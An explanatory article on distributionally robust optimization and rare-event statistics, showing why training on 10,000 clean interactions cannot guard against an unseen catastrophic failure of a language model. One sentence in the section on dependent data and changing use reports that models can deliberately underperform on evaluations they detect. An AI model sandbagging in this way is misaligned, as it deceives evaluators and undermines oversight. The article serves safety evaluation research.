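# Robust training against failures that never appear in the training sample

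## The training objective and the worked example

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for training a model, or making another decision, without knowing the exact probabilities of the cases that will arise. Ordinary training lowers a model's average error over a set of examples. DRO lowers its average error under the least favourable of many probability distributions, usually all close in some sense to the examples. The method grew out of operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to models whose rare errors are serious, including language models.

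A failure that happens once in a hundred thousand uses will often be missing from a developer's training data, and many DRO methods only reweight the examples in that data. Whether a method can guard against a missing failure depends on which distributions it covers.

### Loss and average-loss training

The *loss* ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly a model with adjustable parameters θ behaves on one case z, such as an image to classify or a conversation to continue. A larger loss is worse. For a classifier, the standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer.

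For a chat model, the loss can come from a judge. OpenAI took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had five of its recent models each write a new final reply to every conversation. A judge built on GPT-5 Thinking, one of those five models, then graded the replies under 19 categories of misaligned or unsafe behaviour. A developer could turn such grades into a loss by giving 0 to an acceptable reply and larger numbers to worse ones. When the model changes, the developer can reuse the recorded conversations by generating and grading new replies.

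A single reply can look fine by luck, so it helps to measure the probability that a query leads to a harmful output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and found that many queries a model nearly always refuses have a small but non-zero probability of producing harmful output.

What a developer would like to make small is the expected loss under P, the true distribution of cases in use. Nobody knows P, so the usual recipe, which van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, sets out in detail, puts the *empirical distribution* in its place. This is the distribution that gives each of the n training examples z₁, …, zₙ probability 1/n. Training then minimises the average loss on the sample:

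(1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

The *support* of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives positive probability. For the empirical distribution, this is the set of observed examples. The *event set* is larger and contains all cases that the developer regards as possible, observed or not. An *unseen failure* is a case with very high loss that can occur in use but is not in the training sample.

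### Why an average is not enough

A rare bad case barely changes an average. If 999 replies have loss 0 and one has loss 10, the average is 0.01, the same as if every reply had a trivial loss of 0.01. The two situations are therefore equally good under average-loss training, though most people would prefer the second.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of speech recognisers that perform well on average but poorly for people with minority accents. They also ran a simulation in which the relation between input and output was different in about 5% of cases. As they increased the robustness of training, the 90th percentile of the loss fell and the average loss rose slightly, which is the trade-off that users of these methods accept.

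The same concern arises when developers fine-tune chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give replies that a learned reward model scores highly. Some versions add a limit on expected harmfulness. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe replies can offset harmful ones in this expectation, which leaves rare, severely harmful replies uncontrolled. According to *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), handling the problem takes more compute for agents that take many steps, because runs seldom reach the states that produce the worst outcomes and every run requires several model calls.

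*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) gives an older argument for minimizing the largest loss in the sample. It considers training data that mix many typical examples with a few rare ones. Those few can be enough for a model to learn both kinds, as long as training continues until the model gets the rare ones right too. The argument requires at least a few rare examples in the data.

### The DRO objective

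DRO replaces the single empirical distribution with a set of distributions, the *ambiguity set* U, and solves

min over θ of [ max over Q in U of E_Q ℓ(θ, z) ]

Here E_Q ℓ(θ, z) is the expected loss when cases are drawn from the distribution Q. The inner maximum is the current model's highest expected loss over the distributions in U, and the distribution that produces it is the *worst-case distribution*. The outer minimum is over models, so the objective selects the model whose highest expected loss is lowest. The worst-case distribution depends on θ, so it changes during training.

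In machine learning, the ambiguity set U is usually a *ball* containing all distributions within a *radius* r of a reference distribution, which is usually the empirical distribution. With a radius of 0, DRO reduces to average-loss training. At the other extreme, U can contain every distribution on the event set. The worst-case distribution then puts all its probability on the worst possible case, and DRO becomes classical robust optimization. Kuhn and colleagues consider classical robust optimization overly conservative for many practical problems because it treats every possible case alike, however improbable.

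When every distribution in the ball has its support inside the sample, the developer can take a training step by computing the loss on each example, solving for the worst-case weights q₁, …, qₙ, and updating θ with the gradient of each example's loss multiplied by its weight. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes the inner step as an adversarial reweighting chosen after the losses are computed. For large datasets, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) solves for the weights within small random batches. In the paper's experiments, the resulting error became negligible at batch sizes as small as 10, and its methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that process the whole dataset at every step.

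Duchi and Namkoong first write the objective with the true distribution P at the centre of the ball. This form guarantees that the model's expected loss under any distribution Q in the ball is at most the worst-case value. They then replace P with the empirical distribution, because that is the one a developer has. The change matters for unseen failures because the empirical distribution gives them zero probability, while P gives positive probability to every failure that can occur.

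### f-divergences

A ball needs a measure of how far Q is from the reference P. For finitely many cases, an *f-divergence* is the sum

D_f(Q‖P) = Σ P(z) · f( Q(z) / P(z) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If Q equals P, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. The further the ratios stray from 1, the larger the sum, and the choice of f sets the price. Three common choices are:

- chi-squared, with f(t) = (t − 1)²
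- Kullback–Leibler (KL), with f(t) = t ln t
- total variation, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|

A sample of five cases has losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Each case has probability 0.2 under the empirical distribution, so the average loss is 0.4. If Q puts probability one half on each of the two worst cases, the ratios of Q's probabilities to the empirical ones are 0, 0, 0, 2.5 and 2.5. The chi-squared divergence is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2.25 + 2.25)/5 = 1.5, the KL divergence is ln 2.5, or about 0.92, and the total variation is 0.6. So Q is in a chi-squared ball of radius 1.5 but not in one of radius 1. Radii from different papers can be compared only after checking how each paper defines the divergence. For example, Levy and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-squared function, so their radius for the same ball is half as large.

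For a small chi-squared ball, the worst case has a closed form. The expected loss can exceed the average by at most √(r · V), where V is the variance of the observed losses, and the worst-case distribution reaches that limit as long as this requires no negative weights. In the example, V is 0.068, so with r = 0.2 the worst-case expected loss is 0.4 + √0.0136, or about 0.517.

When P(z) = 0 and Q(z) > 0, the ratio Q(z)/P(z) is undefined, so the definition needs a convention. *Drago* (2024), a method for solving DRO problems faster, follows a common one and sets the divergence to infinity, which excludes every such Q from every ball. Infinity is the natural value for KL and chi-squared, but total variation stays finite.

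### Conditional value-at-risk

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. In the five-case sample, CVaR at level 0.4 is the average of the two largest losses, (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Writers in finance often give the level as 1 − α instead, so their "95%" means α = 0.05.

CVaR is also a worst case over weights, and so it is a DRO objective. Levy and colleagues write it for a sample as

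max over q of Σ qᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ), with the weights adding up to 1 and each qᵢ between 0 and 1/(αn)

The two definitions agree because the maximum puts as much weight as the cap allows on the largest loss, then on the next largest, until no weight is left. At α = 0.4 and n = 5, the cap is 1/(0.4 · 5) = 0.5, so the two worst cases each get weight 0.5. At α = 0.5, the cap is 0.4, so the two worst cases each get weight 0.4 and the third-worst gets half that, 0.2, which gives a weighted average loss of 0.62. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) instead round the number of cases up when they estimate CVaR from a sample, which would give the plain average of the three worst losses, about 0.567.

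| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| Empirical distribution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.400 |
| Worst case, chi-squared ball, r = 0.2 | 0.097 | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.269 | 0.337 | 0.517 |
| Worst case, CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.620 |
| Worst case, CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.700 |

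Duchi and Namkoong interpret the weighted form as describing groups of people or cases. CVaR at level α is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the whole, and nobody has to know in advance which subpopulation that is. At α = 1 the subpopulation is everyone, so CVaR is the ordinary average loss. As α shrinks, CVaR rises toward the largest loss, and for a sample of n cases it equals the largest loss once α is 1/n or less.

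Liu and colleagues use CVaR to fine-tune language models. For each prompt, they sample several replies from the model and maximise the average reward of the worst fraction α of those replies. They train one model that takes α as an input, so a user can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing. On language models of up to 8 billion parameters, it performed comparably to models trained separately for each value of α.

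### The 10,000 recorded interactions

Developers train and test on records of real use. OpenAI, for example, analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations for 20 categories of undesired behaviour. But according to Jones and colleagues, typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. An evaluation on a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would appear about a hundred times in ten billion uses.

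In a smaller version of the same situation, a developer has n = 10,000 recorded interactions with a deployed model, each drawn independently from the true distribution P. The model's loss is 100 on one kind of catastrophic failure, F, and at most 1 in every other possible case. F has a true probability of 10⁻⁵ per use and does not appear in the sample, so every loss in the sample is at most 1. Over ten million uses, F would occur about 100 times.

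A developer who knew P could compute the true average loss and CVaR. F contributes 100 · 10⁻⁵ = 0.001 to the average, so a model that averages 0.05 on everything else would score 0.051. CVaR under P is much more sensitive to F. At level 10⁻⁴, F makes up a tenth of the worst cases, so CVaR is at least 0.1 · 100 = 10. A developer with only the sample would get a CVaR of at most 1 at every level, because it is an average of observed losses, none of which exceeds 1.

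Suppose a second model behaves exactly like the current one except on F, which it handles safely, with loss 0. Replacing the current model with this one would prevent about 100 catastrophes in ten million uses. A training objective accounts for F only if it gives the second model a lower value than the current one.

The average over the 10,000 interactions is the same for both models, and so is any other objective that only reweights those interactions. Training on such an objective could improve behaviour on F only as a side effect of improving behaviour elsewhere. For an objective to differ between the two models, it has to give F some weight, which requires information beyond the sample. That information might be an event set that includes F, a distance measure under which F is close enough to a recorded interaction to be included, as in Wasserstein balls, or a generative model that can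 produce F.

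## What a sample shows about failures it does not contain

Before choosing a training objective, a developer can calculate how much they can learn about a failure such as F from 10,000 clean interactions. Like the worked example, this calculation assumes that the interactions are independent draws from the true distribution P.

### The chance of missing a failure

A failure with probability p per use is absent from one interaction with probability 1 − p, and from n independent interactions with probability

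(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation works for small p, where ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For F, np is 10,000 · 10⁻⁵ = 0.1, so the chance that the sample contains no example of F is 0.905. If 100 developers each recorded 10,000 interactions with the same model, about 90 of them would have no example.

To see a failure at least once with 95% probability, a developer needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this takes roughly 3/p interactions. For F, that is 300,000 interactions, thirty times the sample size.

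| Failure probability per use | Chance that 10,000 interactions miss it | Interactions needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.00005 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ (F) | 0.905 | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 3,000,000 |

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses rare-event sampling because of this sparsity. The method concentrates tests on severe cases while keeping track of their probability.

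### The highest failure rate a clean sample allows

In practice the developer does not know p and has only the clean sample. The usual step is to rule out every value of p that would have made such a sample improbable. If δ is the error probability the developer accepts, typically 0.05, the largest value left standing solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.995 × 10⁻⁴. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives a shortcut by taking logarithms of the same equation, which gives np ≈ −ln δ ≈ 3 and so a bound of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report series of operations with no complications.

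The 95% means that, whatever the true p, the bound falls below p in at most 5% of samples. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of lying under the bound.

For F the bound is thirty times the true rate. The developer can rule out neither zero catastrophes in ten million uses nor 3,000, though the expected number is 100. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the exact formula to a model's replies to one fixed prompt and also compute a lower limit. When none of the sampled replies is harmful, the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is then about 3.7/n, because they divide δ between the two limits.

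When a sample contains some kinds of failure and the developer wants to bound the probability of each of the others, the bound must be slightly larger. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives ln(M/δ)/n as the simple correction for M possible kinds. With 1,000 kinds, the bound is about 10⁻³ in the example. The stated confidence no longer holds if M counts only the kinds missing from the sample, because which kinds are missing depends on the data.

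### How often something new turns up

The *missing mass* is the total probability of the kinds of case absent from the sample, that is, the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size n. Painsky traces the estimate to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher.

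A sample of 20 requests to a chat model contains nine bug fixes, six explanations, three translations, one tax question and one poem. Two kinds occur only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request is of a new kind is 2/20, or 10%. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains this estimate by treating each request in turn as a fresh draw and checking whether its kind appears among the other 19. Only the tax question and the poem are new in this sense, so averaging over all 20 requests gives 2/20.

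The estimated chance that the next case will be of a new kind, called the missing mass, depends on how the developer sorts cases into kinds. If every distinct conversation is its own kind, nearly all of them occur once and the estimate is close to 100%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies missing mass to failures and lets the developer choose what counts as new. For example, a failure might count as new if it falls in a new category, if it differs enough from earlier ones, or if existing safeguards would not have stopped it. The method gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The paper tests the method on real sessions with coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. Certifying that the chance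 of a new kind of failure was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average.

Good–Turing is much too imprecise to estimate the probability of F. The 10,000 interactions contain no failures, so no kind of failure occurs exactly once, and Good–Turing estimates the probability of unseen failures as 0 instead of 10⁻⁵. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimator's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n. At n = 10,000, this gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.008, roughly 800 times the probability of F.

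A bound on missing mass also does not limit how severe the unseen failures are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can bound the expected harm of unseen failures if the harm itself has no limit. In the worked example the loss is at most 100, so a failure probability of at most 3 × 10⁻⁴ can add at most 0.03 to the average loss. If the limit were a million, the same probability could add 300. Even with the limit of 100, the clean sample barely constrains CVaR at level 10⁻⁴. Without F, CVaR is at most 1. If F had probability 3 × 10⁻⁴, CVaR would be 100 because F would fill the whole tail.

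### A fresh loss above every recorded one

There is a related result about the size of losses that needs no sorting into kinds. Suppose a developer measures a finished model's loss on n interactions that played no part in its training, and then a fresh interaction arrives. All n + 1 losses come from the same distribution, so each has the same chance of being the largest. The fresh loss therefore exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most

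1/(n + 1)

The "at most" allows for ties. With n = 10,000 the limit is about 10⁻⁴, so on average at most 1,000 of the next ten million uses would produce a loss above the sample maximum. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove a general version for *exchangeable* values, meaning values whose joint distribution stays the same in any order. Like the rule of three, the result limits only how often larger losses occur, so if the previous maximum is 1, new losses of 1.01 and 100 count the same.

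The interactions must have played no part in training. Training lowers the loss on the training examples more than on new ones, so a new loss is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. In the extreme case, a model memorises a perfect reply to every training prompt, so its largest training loss is 0 and its loss on almost any new prompt may be higher.

The same problem affects the zero-failure bound. A developer who trains a model until it no longer fails on 10,000 recorded prompts cannot put n = 10,000 into the rule of three. Setting aside half the data for testing restores the guarantee but doubles the bound to 6 × 10⁻⁴. It also works only once, because the test data become training data if the developer changes the model in response to the results.

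### Dependent data and changing use

Interactions in real logs are rarely independent. Suppose the 10,000 interactions come from 500 users with 20 interactions each, and F occurs in every interaction with users who have one unusual software set-up, and in no others. The developer then has only 500 independent chances to see F, so the rule-of-three bound is 3/500 = 0.006, twenty times the original bound.

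Good–Turing can fail even more badly when neighbouring items are dependent. Pananjady and colleagues consider a sequence in which each item usually repeats the one before it, with a very large number of possible kinds. Few kinds occur exactly once, so the estimate is at most 1/4 on average even when more than 3/4 of the probability belongs to unseen kinds, and collecting more data does not remove the error. They correct this by removing each item together with a window of its neighbours, then checking whether the item appears in the rest of the sequence.

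A hidden common cause creates a similar problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. If each of two steps succeeds independently with probability r, the agent passes both at the first attempt with probability r². But if one hidden factor decides every attempt, such as whether the agent has a certain piece of knowledge, the probability is r, which is a hundred times higher when r = 0.01.

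Deployment may also differ from the period of collection. If no case is more than B times as likely in deployment as it was during collection, the rule of three becomes 3B/n. Li and colleagues extend their bound to such shifts, provided that the developer knows the ratio between the two distributions and that ratio is bounded. For cases that could not occur during collection, such as requests involving a tool that the developer added later, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Attackers can also make a very rare event common by finding a prompt that causes F and sharing it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect.

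Grading errors also loosen the bound. If a judge detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure probability from a sample with no recorded failures is twice what it would be with perfect grading.

### Two distributions, one sample

Better statistical methods cannot remove the basic difficulty. Let P₀ be the true distribution P with F removed and the other probabilities scaled up to add to 1. A sample of n independent draws from P misses F with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and samples that miss F have exactly the same distribution as samples of the same size from P₀.

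A learner is any procedure that turns a sample into a model, for example by minimising average loss or the worst-case loss over an ambiguity set. Given the same sample, a learner returns the same model whether the data came from P or from P₀. If it uses random numbers, it returns each model with the same probability in both cases. In the worked example, a sample from P contains no failures with probability 0.905.

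This matters most when a safeguard also does harm. Suppose one prevents F but spoils some harmless replies, which adds 0.0005 to the average loss. Under P, it is worth having because it also removes F's contribution of 0.001, but under P₀ it only does harm. A developer with only the clean sample has to make the same choice in both cases, so the choice will be wrong in one of them.

The sample alone does not justify choosing the second model in the worked example, even though that model is a free improvement, better under P and no worse under P₀. To prefer it, the developer has to know that the two models differ on F and that F is bad. Another model might be safe on F and catastrophic on some other unseen case, and the sample gives no reason to choose between them. Near misses in the sample are not enough on their own either, because P and P₀ contain the same near misses in almost the same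 proportions. They are evidence about F only under an assumption that connects them to it.

A clean sample can still shift a developer's beliefs a little. A developer who thinks P and P₀ equally likely should multiply the odds on P by 0.905 after seeing it, which lowers the probability of P from 50% to 47.5%. Kaur does a similar calculation for benchmarks, comparing a given harm rate with half that rate. A clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds on the higher rate about fourteenfold if that rate is 1%, but by only about 0.3% if it is 10⁻⁵. Even 100,000 clean independent tests halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and F is rarer than that.

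### Information that could break the tie

Breaking the tie requires information from outside the sample. A developer who includes F in the event set can give it as much probability as the clean sample allows. The likelihood ball does this, and at a suitable radius it reproduces the zero-failure bound. But the developer must already have thought of F and have some idea of its loss.

A distance measure can cover failures that nobody has listed, and so can a generative model if it learned enough about them in its own training. With an assumption about the shape of the tail, the developer can use the largest recorded losses to estimate how often larger ones occur, but this doesn't provide examples to train on. The developer can also search for failures by running the model on inputs chosen to make it fail. If the search finds F, the developer can add a real example of it to the training data.

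The distance, the generative model and the tail shape all rest on assumptions that the clean sample cannot confirm, and these can greatly change the conclusion. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four steps and ten failed attempts at each step. If a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, we can conclude from this record, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, we can conclude the same for only 10 attempts.

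## How CVaR and divergence balls become the maximum training loss

A developer worried about a failure with probability 10⁻⁵ might train on CVaR at level 10⁻⁵, the average loss over the worst 1 in 100,000 cases. This is a sensible target under the true distribution P. But on 10,000 recorded interactions, CVaR at any level of 10⁻⁴ or below is the largest training loss. The worst-case loss over a divergence ball that only reweights the sample also equals the largest training loss once the radius is big enough, though most radii in use are much smaller.

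### The weight cap in CVaR

CVaR at level α is the largest weighted average of the training losses when no example's weight can exceed 1/(αn). The cap comes from the subpopulation view, in which a group with total probability α is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. This multiplies each probability by 1/α, turning 1/n into 1/(αn). The worst-case weights are 1/(αn) on each of the αn largest losses and 0 on the rest, so CVaR is the average of those αn losses.

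When αn is not a whole number, let k be its whole part and δ the remainder, and sort the losses from largest to smallest as ℓ₍₁₎, ℓ₍₂₎ and so on. The k largest losses get the full cap, and the next one gets what is left:

CVaR = [ℓ₍₁₎ + … + ℓ₍ₖ₎ + δ · ℓ₍ₖ₊₁₎] / (αn)

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* uses this formula to compute CVaR on its samples.

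If αn is 1 or less, the cap is at least 1. No weight can exceed 1, so the worst case puts all the weight on the largest loss. In the formula, αn < 1 gives k = 0 and δ = αn, which leaves ℓ₍₁₎, and αn = 1 gives k = 1 and the same result. Rounding αn up to a whole number, as Löhr and colleagues do, also gives the largest loss.

The table compares training CVaR in the worked example with CVaR under P. The ranges arise because the other losses in the tail can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

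| Level α | αn | What training CVaR averages | Training CVaR, no F in the sample | Training CVaR, one F in the sample | CVaR under P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 100 largest losses | at most 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 10 largest losses | at most 1 | 10 to 10.9 | 1 to 2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | the largest loss | at most 1 | 100 | 10 to 10.9 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | the largest loss | at most 1 | 100 | 100 |

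If F does appear once in the training sample, training CVaR at the first three levels overstates its contribution tenfold, because one case in 10,000 is ten times F's true rate.

### Collapse inside a batch

Developers train large models on small random batches and often compute the worst case within each batch. The same arithmetic then applies with the batch size b in place of n. With α = 0.01 and batches of 64, αb is 0.64, so each step trains only on the largest loss in the batch. The same happens for every α up to 1/64, so lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0001 does not change the training run.

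Training on batch maxima puts less weight on the largest loss than training on the maximum of the whole sample. The example with the largest loss appears in only 0.64% of batches of 64, so its average weight is 0.0064 instead of 1. Levy and colleagues prove that the average batch CVaR never exceeds the CVaR of the distribution that the batches come from. For losses between 0 and B, the shortfall is at most of order B/√(αb). The shortfall can never exceed B anyway, so this bound adds nothing when αb is below 1.

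### Collapse radii for divergence balls

For balls that only reweight, the question is at what radius the ball contains the distribution that puts all its weight on one example. Writing qᵢ for the weights, the KL divergence from the empirical distribution is

KL = Σ qᵢ ln(n qᵢ)

The KL divergence of the example weights from uniform is 0 when the weights are equal and reaches its maximum, ln n, when one example has all the weight. A KL ball with radius at least ln n therefore contains every reweighting of the sample, and its worst-case expected loss is the maximum training loss. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2.

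The Pearson chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², simplifies to

χ² = n Σ qᵢ² − 1

The χ² divergence from the uniform distribution over n training examples is at most n − 1, so with 10,000 examples the worst-case loss over a χ² ball becomes the maximum training loss at a radius of 9,999. Levy and colleagues include a factor of ½ in the divergence, which makes that radius 4,999.5.

Total variation stays finite when Q includes new cases, so an ordinary total variation ball can contain more than reweightings of the training sample. Kuhn and colleagues note that much of the literature adds a condition that excludes new cases. The worst case in this restricted ball moves probability r from the smallest losses to the largest one, and at r = 1 − 1/n the expected loss equals the maximum training loss.

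Collapse happens earlier when examples tie for the largest loss. If m of the n examples share it, a ball reaches the maximum once it contains the distribution that spreads its weight evenly over those m. This takes a radius of ln(n/m) for KL and n/m − 1 for chi-squared. Ties are common when a judge grades replies as 0 or 1. If 500 of the 10,000 replies fail, the KL ball reaches the maximum at r = ln 20, about 3, and the chi-squared ball at r = 19. CVaR reaches it at α = 0.05.

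The same calculation converts a radius into a CVaR level. A KL ball of radius r contains the distribution that weights the worst e⁻ʳ fraction of the examples equally, so its worst-case expected loss is at least the CVaR at level e⁻ʳ. For a chi-squared ball, the level is 1/(1 + r). With a KL radius of 4.6, the worst-case expected loss is at least the average loss on about the worst 1% of examples, or 100 examples in this sample.

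### The dual formula

Finding the worst-case weights separately at every training step can be slow. Kuhn and colleagues give an equivalent formula, the *dual*, which replaces the maximum over n weights with a minimum over two numbers, c and λ ≥ 0:

worst-case expected loss = min over c and λ of [ c + λr + (1/n) Σ λ f*( (ℓᵢ − c)/λ ) ]

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and f* is the *convex conjugate* of f, meaning that f*(y) is the largest value of yt − f(t) over t ≥ 0. The number λ acts as a price on divergence, and c enforces the rule that the weights add up to 1. For KL, f*(y) = e^(y−1), and solving for c leaves

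min over λ > 0 of [ λr + λ ln( (1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) ) ]

This version gives another proof of the collapse to the largest training loss, M. The sum inside the logarithm is at least exp(M/λ), so the whole expression is at least M + λ(r − ln n). If r ≥ ln n, this bound is at least M, and the expression approaches M as λ goes to 0, so its minimum is M.

The dual contains only the n recorded losses at every radius, so a developer can't bring F into the objective by choosing a moderate radius.

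In principle, a developer can minimise the dual jointly over θ, c and λ using ordinary gradient descent. Levy and colleagues report that λ makes this method unstable for a chi-squared ball with a fixed radius, and earlier researchers found that it failed to converge in practice.

### Usual radii and the variance expansion

The usual statistical choice of radius is r = ρ/n, where ρ is a constant. To see how much one example can gain from this, raise its weight from 1/n to (1 + a)/n and lower all the others equally. The chi-squared divergence is then a²/(n − 1), which stays within ρ/n as long as a is at most about √ρ. The largest possible weight is therefore about

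(1 + √ρ)/n

With ρ = 3.84, which gives a 95% confidence interval, an example's weight is at most 2.96/n. An example with 0.01% of the weight in the average loss can have at most 0.03% in the worst case.

| Ball on 10,000 examples | Radius | Largest weight one example can get |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, 95% interval | 0.000384 | 0.0003 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.010 |
| Chi-squared | 100 | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared, collapse | 9,999 | 1 |
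| KL, 95% interval | 0.000192 | 0.00035 |
| KL | 1 | 0.155 |
| KL | 5 | 0.615 |
| KL, collapse | 9.21 | 1 |

The same radius allows different amounts of reweighting in the two balls. At r = 1, a KL ball allows 15 times as much weight on a single example as a chi-squared ball does.

For a small chi-squared ball, the worst-case expected loss is the mean plus √(rV), where V is the variance of the training losses. The weights that produce it are

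qᵢ = (1/n) · [1 + √(r/V) · (ℓᵢ − mean)]

Each example's weight rises or falls in proportion to how far its loss is from the mean. No weight may be negative, a condition that *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) states for every model near the best one. The paper writes the extra term as √(2ρV/n), which corresponds to defining the divergence with a factor of ½.

Other smooth divergences behave in nearly the same way, because every smooth f looks like a parabola close to t = 1. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses and f scaled so that f″(1) = 2,

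worst-case expected loss = mean + √(rV) + a remainder that shrinks faster than √r

For KL, f″(1) = 1, so the extra term is √(2rV). DRO with a ball of reweightings is therefore, at small radii, ordinary training plus a penalty on the standard deviation of the training losses.

### The case for small balls

Statisticians designed these small balls to correct sampling error in the mean, not to cover missing failures. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) shows that, with ρ set from the chi-squared distribution, the lowest and highest expected losses in the ball are the endpoints of a confidence interval for the true mean. For a wide range of smooth divergences, the interval's coverage converges to the stated level as n grows.

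A model with a slightly higher average loss but a much lower variance is often the safer choice, since its average is less likely to be due to luck. But penalising the variance directly can make the optimisation very hard, even when the loss is convex in the model's parameters. The worst-case expected loss stays convex in that case, so Kuhn and colleagues recommend it as a practical substitute.

In the worked example, suppose the sample's average loss is 0.05. Since the losses lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.0475. With r = 3.84/10,000, the worst-case expected loss is at most 0.05 + 0.0043 = 0.0543. The true mean, including F's contribution, is 0.051, so the interval's upper end can exceed it even though the sample contains no F.

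This works because F adds only 0.001 to the mean. If the loss on F were 1,000 instead of 100, the true mean would be 0.06, and the upper end would fall below it in nearly all samples without F, which make up about 90% of samples. The 95% guarantee holds for a fixed distribution in the limit as n grows, and 10,000 interactions are too few when one event in 100,000 accounts for much of the mean.

Even when the interval covers the true mean, it does not help a developer choose between the current model and the one that handles F safely.

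### The effective tail sample

CVaR at level α relies on about αn of the n examples, so αn is its *effective tail sample*. For losses between 0 and B, *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a sampling error of order B/√(αn), and never more than B, separate from the extra error caused by protecting the privacy of individual records. An average over all n examples has an error of order B/√n, so CVaR at level 0.01 is about as hard to estimate as an average from a sample 100 times smaller.

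In the worked example, B is 100. Ignoring constants, the bound allows an error of about 10 at α = 10⁻², 32 at α = 10⁻³ and 100 at α = 10⁻⁴, which is the entire range of the loss. At α = 10⁻⁵, the error from a clean sample is nearly that large, since the estimate is at most 1 and the true value is 100.

Choosing between models requires a larger tail sample. Mansouri's bound on the error of picking the best of M candidates is of order B√(ln(2M)/(αn)). With 1,000 candidates, ln(2M) is 7.6, so the tail sample size αn must be well above 8 for the bound to be useful.

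Mansouri also calculates that one record can move the training CVaR by at most B/(αn), or B if αn is below 1. For α = 10⁻³ in the example, the bound is 10. A single occurrence of F in the sample can therefore determine which model training selects. Mislabelled examples often have very high losses, so they can also dominate a small tail sample.

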